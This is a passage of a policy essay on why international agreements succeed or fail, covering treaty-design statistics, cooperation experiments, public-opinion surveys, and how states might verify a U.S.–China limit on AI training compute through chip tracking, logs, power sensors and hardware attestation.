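The table includes only signed agreements, so it cannot show which problem prevents more agreements. Suppose that 100 possible agreements face only a verification problem and another 100 face only a distribution problem. If governments sign 20 of the first group and 60 of the second, a sample of treaties will make distribution problems look three times as common as verification problems, even though verification stopped 80 agreements and distribution stopped 40. Fearon described this selection effect, which a larger sample of treaties would not remove.

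Koremenos devotes an appendix of *The Continent of International Law* to the problem, using the decades of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba as an example. She argues that results from observed agreements can still apply more widely if those agreements are effectively a random subset for the relationship being studied. This condition is more plausible for some questions than for others. For example, governments that fear cheating may well choose similar clauses whether or not their talks eventually succeed.

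### Which provisions accompany which problem

The sample is therefore better suited to showing how governments deal with each problem. A third of the agreements provide for some kind of punishment. After allowing for the subject, the number of parties and the other problems, Koremenos found that an enforcement problem raised the chance of such a provision by about 30 percentage points. The increase was about 42 points when a government wanted to bind its own successors. In 1973, for example, Mauritius signed an investment treaty with France partly to reassure foreign investors that a later government would not seize their property.

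Uncertainty about behaviour raised the chance of a punishment provision by only about 12 percentage points, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Koremenos had expected a clearer effect, reasoning that harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of getting caught. She suggests that governments facing this uncertainty mainly need a way to clarify what happened. That seems reasonable, since a state that cannot tell whether its partner has cheated will struggle to use a right to retaliate.

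The statistical model correctly predicts whether a punishment provision is present in about 85 percent of agreements. Always guessing that there is no such provision would be right 67 percent of the time, so knowing the problems behind an agreement improves the prediction a good deal but leaves some cases unexplained. One is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provisions although a cheater could gain a great deal. Koremenos argues that in such cases the parties understand that punishment is possible and leave it informal. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a missing clause can count as support. She expected informal punishment to be more common among dissimilar states. Two measures of democracy supported this, but a third did not, and differences in voting at the United Nations were too small to be convincing.

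Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, which ranges from reports by the parties to checks by an outside body. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent give international organisations a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This is consistent with governments taking verification most seriously when they limit weapons.

States can also address disputes over terms by using vague wording. Koremenos and Hong argue that this works when states don't all have to do the same thing. If one country bans work by anyone under 18 and another sets the limit at 15, both may still prefer this to having no agreement on child labour. States can also attach reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions. About a third of the human rights agreements had reservations, compared with 1 percent of the economic ones. Koremenos and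 Hong contrast this with arms control between great powers. If a treaty said only "reduce ballistic weapons", the state that cut more could end up worse off than without a treaty. Vague wording therefore can't resolve rivals' disagreements about numbers.

### High compliance and shallow promises

A treaty's provisions don't show whether it changes what states do. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly keep their agreements, even though other states rarely punish violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that most violations come from ambiguous rules or a lack of capacity, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because most treaties require them to do little more than they would have done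 anyway.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually offer larger gains but also create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. States that doubt their ability to enforce a deep agreement may sign a shallow one and comply with it.

A small calculation shows how this can hide a verification problem. In it, two states can each cut their pollution by 10 or 20 percent, and their discount rate is 0.1. As in Fearon's model, cooperation ends for good once either state catches the other cheating.

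| Cut by each state | Yearly benefit from the other's cut | Yearly cost of one's own cut | Longest detection lag at which both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 | 1 | 13.9 years |
| 20 percent | 8 | 4 | 6.9 years |

The larger cut gives each state a gain of 4 a year instead of 3. The states can enforce it if detection takes six years, but if detection takes 13 years, they can enforce only the smaller cut. A researcher would find perfect compliance in both cases and might conclude that slow detection did no harm, although it reduced each state's gain by a quarter.

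Koremenos's sample somewhat supports the view that enforcement matters. Only 6 of the 234 agreements offer help to states that struggle to comply, while 77 provide for punishment. But the sample counts every agreement once, including a two-page, one-year agreement on fighting locusts, so it can't show whether ambitious agreements are rare.

Downs and colleagues also face a difficulty, because measuring a treaty's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it. High compliance might also mean that enforcement works well. And a shallow treaty doesn't show which obstacle kept it shallow. The states may have feared cheating, or they may have wanted cuts of different sizes and settled on what both would accept.

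### Cooperation when players cannot be sure what happened

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher sets the payoffs. In a typical study, students play a Prisoners' Dilemma for money over a computer network. After each round the computer decides at random whether the same pair will continue, and a higher chance of continuing gives them a longer shadow of the future. Tingley cites an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005), which found that a higher chance of continuing increases cooperation in itself, not just because it makes the game longer.

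Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette studied imperfect monitoring in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009). Players could not see their partner's choices, only a shared signal that tended to be higher when both had cooperated but also varied by chance. The amount of noise differed between groups. Players cooperated less as the signal became noisier, and they often based their next move on whether the latest signal was good or bad. Because the payoffs and the chance of continuing stayed the same, this is direct evidence that poor information about compliance can reduce cooperation.

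Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied a different kind of uncertainty in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In the main version of their experiment, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. A partner saw the resulting move but not whether the player had intended it, much as a government may detect a banned shipment without knowing whether its rival ordered it. After each round, the same pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing another.

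Even if two players always tried to cooperate, errors this frequent would make at least one of them appear to defect in 23 percent of rounds. If they stopped cooperating permanently after the first apparent defection, cooperation would last about four rounds on average. Many of the successful players ignored a first defection, and some tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. The 384 participants cooperated about a third of the time when the benefit of cooperating was 1.5 times its cost, and about 60 percent of the time when it was 2.5 or 4 times the cost.

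These results suggest that monitoring can be adequate without being perfect, especially when both sides have a lot to gain. They also show a weakness in the permanent punishment that Fearon assumed for convenience, since it would destroy an agreement over an honest mistake. But players in a laboratory can be lenient because one betrayal does them little harm, while a government that fears a secret weapon may not be able to wait for a second violation.

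### Shifting power and unequal wealth

Unlike the players in both of these games, those in Tingley's experiment had to bargain over terms. The experiment tested a model Fearon proposed in 1995, in which a long future can make agreement harder when power is shifting. Tingley assigned 36 students to each of two versions. In every round, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost both players 0.2 and started a lottery, whose winner took the whole resource in that round and every later one. The responder had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 percent from then on. The game continued after each round with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other.

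A generous first offer does not protect the responder in later rounds. With a 0.7 chance of continuing, accepting the entire resource in the first round would be worth about 1.56 to the responder, because it could expect only 0.24 in each later round. Rejecting the offer is worth 2.13, so no first offer is high enough. With a 0.3 chance of continuing, rejecting is worth only 0.8, and the responder should accept an offer of 0.73.

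The students followed the theory only partly. They played the experiment twice against a series of partners:

| Share of first-round offers that responders rejected | Longer future (0.7) | Shorter future (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time | 61% | 35% |

There was no real difference the first time. The overall difference the second time was modest, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in the predicted direction about 8 percent of the time. The difference was clearer for generous offers, where the theory predicts it. Tingley thinks the students learned from experience. In a follow-up with a university class, students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games rejected offers 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, but the margin of error ran from 5 points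 less often to 25 points more.

Players knew the odds and saw every offer, so better monitoring would not have helped them. The experiment supports the idea that a commitment problem can ruin a deal that would benefit both sides. It is weaker evidence for the exact model, which predicts that responders will reject every first offer in the longer game and accept any offer of 0.73 or more in the shorter one.

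Alessandro Tavoni and three colleagues examined inequality in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011). Students in groups of six each started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 percent chance that they would all lose everything. Every player could see what the others had given.

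The computer chose the contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups everyone gave €2 a round, while in unequal groups three players gave €4 and three gave nothing. All the groups collected the same amount, but in unequal groups the "poor" players started the fourth round with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Some groups could also announce how much they planned to give, without being bound by it.

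| Groups that reached the target, out of 10 | Equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 | 2 |
| Announcements | 7 | 6 |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely, and announcements seem to have helped, particularly in unequal groups. In successful unequal groups, the rich players tended to offset their advantage by giving more. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only ten groups of each kind. If inequality made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as five successes versus two about a third of the time. Contributions were visible, so the experiment does show that groups can fail without a verification problem. But players could still gain by giving less and leaving the rest to others, so the game isn't purely a dispute over terms.

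None of these experiments varied monitoring and inequality together, and no experiment seems to have varied both the speed of detection and how unequal the terms were in a single bargaining game. In a simple design, pairs of players could first bargain over an equal or an unequal division, then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in which they discovered cheating either quickly or slowly. If Fearon's model of bargaining and enforcement is right, faster detection would improve compliance but sometimes lengthen the bargaining. To test Coe and Vaynman's argument, researchers would also have to let one player use what they learned from monitoring to attack the other.

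### What the public wants from a treaty

Governments may also refuse agreements because voters dislike them. In a survey experiment, researchers describe different versions of an agreement to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their support. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim used this method with a sample of Americans in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), varying whether a trade policy would help or hurt the United States and its trading partner.

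Respondents cared more about gains to Americans than about total gains. Some who saw trade as a competition between countries even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. This goes further than Grieco's claim that states worry about a partner gaining more, since these people wanted the partner to lose. It also weakens the idea that relative gains matter only when governments fear a future war, because a leader without that fear may still face voters who see trade as a competition.

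*Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, 2013) reports an experiment in which people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States chose between pairs of hypothetical climate agreements. The agreements differed in cost, how countries would share it, how many countries took part, who would monitor emissions and what penalties violators would face. People were much less willing to support expensive agreements, and they also cared about how countries shared the cost. Who monitored emissions mattered much less than the cost.

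The survey varied who would monitor emissions, such as a government or an independent commission, but not how likely they were to catch a violation, so it is weak evidence that the public puts terms ahead of verification. People might react much more strongly if they learned that cheating would go unnoticed for ten years. The ranking may also differ for weapons, where a hidden violation could put respondents in danger.

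### Students, voters and governments

Tingley acknowledges that results from students may not apply to political leaders, but he sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. Two studies offer some support for his view. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues, in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), gave similar tasks to 509 students and 92 American policy professionals. Adding an enforcement mechanism made the students more willing to ratify a trade treaty, and the professionals showed similar patterns. Joshua Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), compared experiments run on both leaders and ordinary people and found that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences between them.

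The difference between an individual and a government is probably more serious. A student in an experiment decides alone, knows the exact payoffs and accepts the researcher's word about how often errors occur. Governments are often divided on such questions, as the American government was during the test ban talks, and generals or legislators may block an agreement that the leader wants. No laboratory game reproduces these conflicts, and paying the players more would not change that.

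Surveys are most useful when a government needs public support to ratify a treaty. Even then, researchers present the facts to respondents as settled, while real voters hear rival politicians dispute whether the other side will cheat and who got the better deal. The experiments are therefore more reliable on the direction of an effect than on its size. Students cooperated less when their signals were noisy, which makes it more believable that governments would too, but doesn't show how many inspections would have satisfied Kennedy or Khrushchev.

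## Whether a limit on AI training can be verified

Diplomats in the test ban talks argued over how many visits inspectors needed to tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Monitors of an AI agreement would have to tell forbidden computing from permitted computing, often when both run in the same buildings and on the same chips. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China agree that developers must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and may carry it out only if monitors can follow it. The agreement is meant to warn each side of what the other is training, and doesn't cap what models can do.

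National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access to a site if something didn't match. Daley assumes that both governments want this kind of warning, but verification cannot make a government want it if that government expects a small lead to become a lasting one.

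Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the threshold above which an American executive order temporarily required developers to report models (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the cluster needs 48 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. That would be hard to hide in one place, but 5,000 chips could do the same work in about 19 months, and several smaller sites could share it.

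Monitors would have to establish three things:

- where the chips are
- what the chips are doing
- whether a declared run is as its developer describes it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. These tasks need different evidence, because monitors who repeat part of a declared run can confirm that it was described accurately, but they learn nothing about undeclared sites.

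### Where the chips are

A government can look for large data centers without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need little or no access: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat, and customs records can reveal a sudden rise in imports of advanced chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections.

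This unilateral monitoring adds little risk for the inspected state, because a rival can collect the same evidence without an agreement, but it reveals little about what happens inside a building. Wasil and colleagues think monitors could roughly estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, but they expect such estimates to catch only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so a search for a single large one could miss it. Chips are easier to track because few companies make advanced ones. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments could start this at once, but they would also have to find the chips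 sold before the agreement and prevent smuggling.

Timing signals could also help verify where chips are. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The method reveals only a rough location and requires no visit, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip to identify it. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection before governments can rely on such keys against a well-funded state.

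### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). Scher and Thiergart therefore propose compute accounting. Each data centre records what its chips do, monitors check the record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a country has declared a million chips like those in the example. A hidden training run at the threshold would need only 3.2 percent of them for 90 days, or 0.8 percent of their time if spread over a year. To rule out a single such run, monitors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's computing.

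Operators could write false logs, so monitors need a way to hold them to what they first recorded. One way is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The operator hands over hashes as the work happens and keeps the files. Monitors later pick records at random, and the operator must produce the matching files so that a computer can repeat the work.

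Checking a small sample can be enough. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a false one, however many records there are. If a hidden run accounted for 0.8 percent of a country's records, about 400 checks would give the same chance. Both figures assume that rerunning a falsely described job always exposes it, and that the operator has recorded every job.

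Monitors also need somewhere to repeat the work. The operator must be sure that its code, data and model will not leak from the facility, and the monitor must be sure that the facility will not report a false match. Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could easily build a data centre they both trust. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests repeating the work in a sealed environment on two sets of computers, each supplied and trusted by one side, and comparing the results.

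The hashes must come from a source the operator can't falsify. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the monitor, while an optical splitter would let the operator see everything the monitor received. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device should make it much harder to secretly send out the results of a hidden run inside the building, but it would not stop the run itself, and it does not address undeclared sites.

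Limits on the links between chips depend less on records. When thousands of chips train one model, they must keep exchanging data about how to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes before compression, but a chip answering a customer sends out only a few bytes per word. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. This group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run.

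Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only minor changes. The method suits chips set aside for inference. It can't help with a declared training run, which needs fast links, and it will become less reliable if developers learn to train well over slow links.

With hardware attestation, a chip runs code in a protected area and uses a secret key to sign a statement of what it ran. A developer might use such statements to prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the model or its training data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation still needs research before governments can rely on it for AI chips.

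Some leading chips already have related security features. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think these could be useful but see serious obstacles to adding new ones. Manufacturers would need years to design and sell enough new chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government would therefore struggle to prove that a chip made by its own companies has no hidden functions. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about attaching a separate secure processor to existing chips, which they think engineers could probably design and test in under two years.

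| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | What the inspected side reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, power and customs data | large sites and shipments | governments already use similar methods | little that rivals could not collect anyway |
| Chip counts and cameras | how many chips are at declared sites | could start at once | location, size and layout of sites |
| Logs with hashes | what operators claim the chips did | needs trusted recording devices | little until a check |
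| Partial re-running | whether the claims are true | needs secure facilities | samples of code and data, inside a sealed facility |
| Limits on links | that chips cannot efficiently join a large run | needs small changes to existing equipment | layout and wiring |
| Power sensors | whether a chip is training | researchers have tested single chips | patterns of activity |
| Hardware attestation | what code a chip ran | needs further research | little, if the chip is secure |

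### Tests on single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a power sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did unrelated work. Their classifier distinguished the three activities with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was identifiable mainly because updating a model's parameters produces a distinctive electrical pattern.

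Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. Some disguises lowered the detection rate, but after they improved the classifier, it caught at least 98 percent of the disguised training. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater would have needed more chips or time.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did permitted work, then had a monitor flag anything different. The monitor was given no examples of training. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But when training had contaminated the original recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training and give no sign that it was failing.

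Both tests used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than the largest models. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if each chip in a 32,000-chip cluster raised one every 8.8 hours, monitors would receive about 3,600 an hour. They could ignore most isolated alarms, since a large run would affect thousands of chips at once, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

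Measuring how much computing is done is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone give only a loose upper limit on the amount of hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if monitors can also rerun declared work.

### What four reports consider feasible

The main reports on AI verification differ in how much access they expect governments to grant and how large a violation they want to catch:

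| Report | Assumptions | Possible soon | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | a party is trying to hide its sites or training runs | detecting large facilities from outside | methods built into chips; no timetable |
| Scher and Thiergart | strong political will; cheating by well-funded states | inspections and chip counts | most other methods, which need years of research |
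| Baker and colleagues | violations that use thousands of chips for several months | whistleblower programmes and interviews | reliable technical methods; no fixed date |
| Harack and colleagues | training spread over many sites; fast progress in methods; secret government uses | some separate monitoring devices, within months | rules on data-centre computing, after five years of serious effort |

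Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they needed them very soon. They differ largely because they expect inspectors to have different levels of access. Inspectors who can enter every site and examine its work could replace some of the missing technology. Harack and colleagues want methods that governments would accept even for secret military computing, which rules out most of that access. If a government refuses to admit inspectors to sensitive sites, verification there must wait for better devices.

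Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully implemented it. Combining them would be safer, because a cheater would have to defeat all the layers at once.

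The six layers are still mostly proposals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the violator. A secret programme in an authoritarian state could be particularly hard to detect.

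The reports are also less independent than they appear. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report as well as his own, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the one on six layers. Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* of their report repeats the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. People who hold that view have a strong reason to look for ways to make an agreement work. Their technical claims may still be right, but independent attempts to defeat the proposed systems would be better evidence than agreement among the systems' supporters.

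Progress since 2024 has been modest compared with what a treaty would need. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed sensors, re-running and other ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In June, Cankaya and colleagues' network device was still a design, and in November Kimpson was testing one chip. Slow progress without much government support does not show that the task is impossible, but it suggests that states have yet to begin five years of serious effort.

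### Warning before the model exists

Inspectors may be too late if they find a forbidden training run after its developer has finished and copied the model. They can watch workers cut up a missile, but nobody can prove that every copy of a computer file is gone. Daley therefore argues that monitoring must happen during training, with a fast way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance.

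The detection lag includes every step before the other side can respond. Suppose monitors check a sample of records every 30 days, take 14 days to repeat the work, and then spend 28 days arguing with the operator over an unclear result. In the worst case, they confirm the violation 72 days after the first false record. If the run takes 90 days, they have 18 days left to stop it. A larger cluster is easier to see, but it leaves less time to act because the run finishes sooner. With 64,000 chips, the run would take 45 days and end almost a month before monitors confirmed the violation.

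The three-second delay in Kimpson's test is therefore a small part of the problem. Cankaya notes that a failed check can come from cheating, faulty equipment or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, but it would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. He suggests that they agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, which would continue until they established the cause.

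A threshold can also delay detection. An undeclared run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is legal, and it may look the same as the first 81 days of a forbidden one. Monitors who wait until the total passes 10²⁶ will have proof only after the developer has trained a model with as much compute as the agreement allows without monitoring. Governments could require a short report at a tenth of the threshold, which the cluster in the example would reach after nine days. This would give earlier warning, but many developers who never intended to cross the threshold would also have to report.

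Verification that gives earlier warning may also expose more secrets. Harack and colleagues note that states may want a delay between an activity and its verification to reduce the security risk. A year-old record of experiments is probably less useful to a rival than one from this week, but it is also less useful for stopping a training run.

### How a threshold ages

A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive as developers learn to train better models with the same compute. Estimates of the rate are very uncertain. If training efficiency improves by 3 to 6 times a year, then after two years 10²⁶ FLOP will achieve what would have taken 9 to 36 times as much at the start. Researchers call this larger amount effective compute.

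A developer could also use the improvement to train the same model with fewer chips. After two years, it could match the original 90-day run with about 3,600 chips if efficiency had tripled each year, or about 900 if it had risen sixfold each year. Baker and colleagues consider training runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and 900 chips is below that scale. Faster chips would reduce both numbers further.

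Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. MIRI notes that most ordinary processors are too weak to need monitoring now, but that states will eventually have to change their definition of AI compute. States could dispute the terms again with each change.

An old compute threshold could still help governments spot the leading projects early, because developers who want the most capable models may continue to train with as much compute as they can get. It would be much less useful against a particular danger, such as a model that can help build a weapon, because the compute needed to train such a model would keep falling.

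Reinforcement learning makes the threshold harder to apply. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute can go into producing the attempts, which resembles inference, so monitors would need to know whether the results were later used for training. The sensor tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson covered more conventional training and provide little evidence on this point. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to add the compute from later rounds of reinforcement learning to the model's original total.

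A model can do better on difficult problems if it computes for longer before it answers, and Daley notes that this can produce new capabilities without a new training run. A threshold that counts only training compute would miss these capabilities. Scher and Thiergart recognised in 2024 that future agreements might have to cover both inference and additional training after the main run.

Cankaya thinks a total FLOP count is too coarse to catch secret AI development, even if monitors also know how much compute went to training and how much to inference. He wants evidence that identifies each workload. This would let monitors check many more kinds of rules, but operators would have to protect a far more detailed record of what they do.

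### Data centres with military users

The same data centre may serve a company's customers, its researchers, an intelligence agency and an army. Daley warns that someone checking its training runs could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support secret work. A rival could use this information to choose targets for sabotage or a military strike. This conflict between allowing checks and protecting security is called the transparency-security trade-off.

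Inspecting a data centre also carries a risk that inspecting missiles does not, because someone with access to the computers might copy the model. Inspection could then transfer the advantage that the inspected state wanted to protect, even if the two countries never fought. By Vaynman and Volpe's measures, shared data centres are a bad case for arms control, because their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and closely integrated.

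Governments could exempt military sites, but a country might then use those sites for a forbidden training run. If a country with a million chips exempted 5 percent of them, the 50,000 exempt chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. Harack and colleagues assume that future agreements may have to cover even very sensitive uses, which seems wise if armed forces are likely to train large models.

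It might be better to keep large training clusters apart from other military equipment. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start doing this now, before any agreement exists, so that inspectors could later visit AI sites without learning as much about other secrets. Separation would reduce what Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Harack and colleagues also suggest studying data centres in containers, which monitors could inspect and equip with sensors before an army moved them to a secret location. Separation would not protect secrets inside the AI programme, and it may cost more than sharing chips between military and commercial users.

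### Better analysis and better spying

Automated analysis can find violations in data that reveal little to a human inspector, but Daley points out that it can also find secrets in those data. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of out-of-service chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific publications, and could store the data to examine again years later with better AI systems.

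Daley's central claim is that the problems of verification interact, so solving one can make another worse. A government that fears what a rival might infer from its data provides less of it. The rival is then less certain that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder.

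The argument is plausible, but how strong it is depends on what monitors receive. Better analysis of satellite pictures and job advertisements would help a rival even without an agreement, so a government deciding whether to sign needs to consider how much more the agreement would reveal. A detailed hourly record of a data centre's power use could reveal a lot. If each of 50 sites gave only one yes-or-no answer a month, the answers would contain at most 600 bits of information a year, much less than a single photograph. No future AI system could extract more than that from the answers themselves, though an answer might still confirm a suspicion that came from another source.

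Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford report describes a possible system in which an operator would give monitors hashes of its code, data and models, then later send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the result. If this worked perfectly, states could prove compliance without revealing secrets, but Harack and colleagues expect any real system to fall short.

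Such a system needs a property that Daley calls filterability, which means that the inspected side can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, instead of trusting them to ignore everything else. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks no one has yet shown that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

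Disclosing only the result would move much of the risk from the data to the equipment. Each government would have to let foreign devices into some of its most valuable buildings and send its most valuable files to a shared facility. It would also have to decide what to do if the answer was "no" or the equipment failed. Monitors would then ask for more evidence, and a government with secrets to protect might refuse even if it had complied, just as an innocent Iraq could have refused access to its palaces.

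Daley recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists test possible verification systems together before countries settle their treaty positions, measuring what the systems detect and what sensitive information they leak. An international group of seismologists and other experts did similar work for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. He thinks an AI version would need short cycles of testing and revision, and could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial cooperation.

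## Who would gain and lose from a limit on AI training

Even with perfect verification, governments would have to choose what to limit and how low to set the limit. Suppose a leader has 10 million advanced chips and a follower has 2 million, all as fast as the chips in the earlier examples. Each government can immediately see every chip and training run in the other country, but learns nothing else. If each put all its chips into a single 90-day run, the leader could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the follower a fifth of that.

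### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Chips left (leader, follower) | Ratio | Gap | Largest 90-day run, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 million, 2 million | 5:1 | 8 million | 311, 62 | leader |
| ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | 10 million, 2 million | 5:1 | 8 million | 1, 1 | either, depending on the level |
| freeze on chip stocks | 10 million, 2 million | 5:1 | 8 million | 311, 62 | whichever expects to lose ground without it |
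| 50 percent cut | 5 million, 1 million | 5:1 | 4 million | 156, 31 | leader |
| equal totals of 2 million | 2 million, 2 million | 1:1 | none | 62, 62 | follower |

A low ceiling on each training run would remove the leader's advantage in the largest runs. But the leader could still do 311 runs of that size at once, compared with the follower's 62, so it could test more ideas and serve more customers. A ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP would restrict only the leader, because the follower could not reach it even by using all its chips for 90 days. The follower might prefer the higher ceiling because it would give up nothing, or the lower one because both sides' largest runs would be the same size.

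A ceiling also lets both sides keep adding chips, which makes it easier to break out of the agreement later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both paused research for two years but kept adding compute, it would then need only 5.7 months.

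A freeze on chip stocks would keep the gap between the leader and the follower from growing. According to *AI chips*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the leader's stock of 10 million chips and the follower's 2 million both grew at that rate, after a year the leader would have the equivalent of 25 million of today's chips and the follower 5 million. The ratio would still be 5:1, but the gap would have grown from 8 million to 20 million.

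The gap in chips matters more if they mainly run copies of AI systems that do useful work, because the leader can run proportionally more copies. It matters less if chips mainly speed up research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so a 5:1 advantage in chips would make the leader's research about 2.2 times as fast. The two sides would also have to decide whether a freeze covers the number of chips or their total computing power. If it covers only the number, the side with better chip designers can keep improving its stock.

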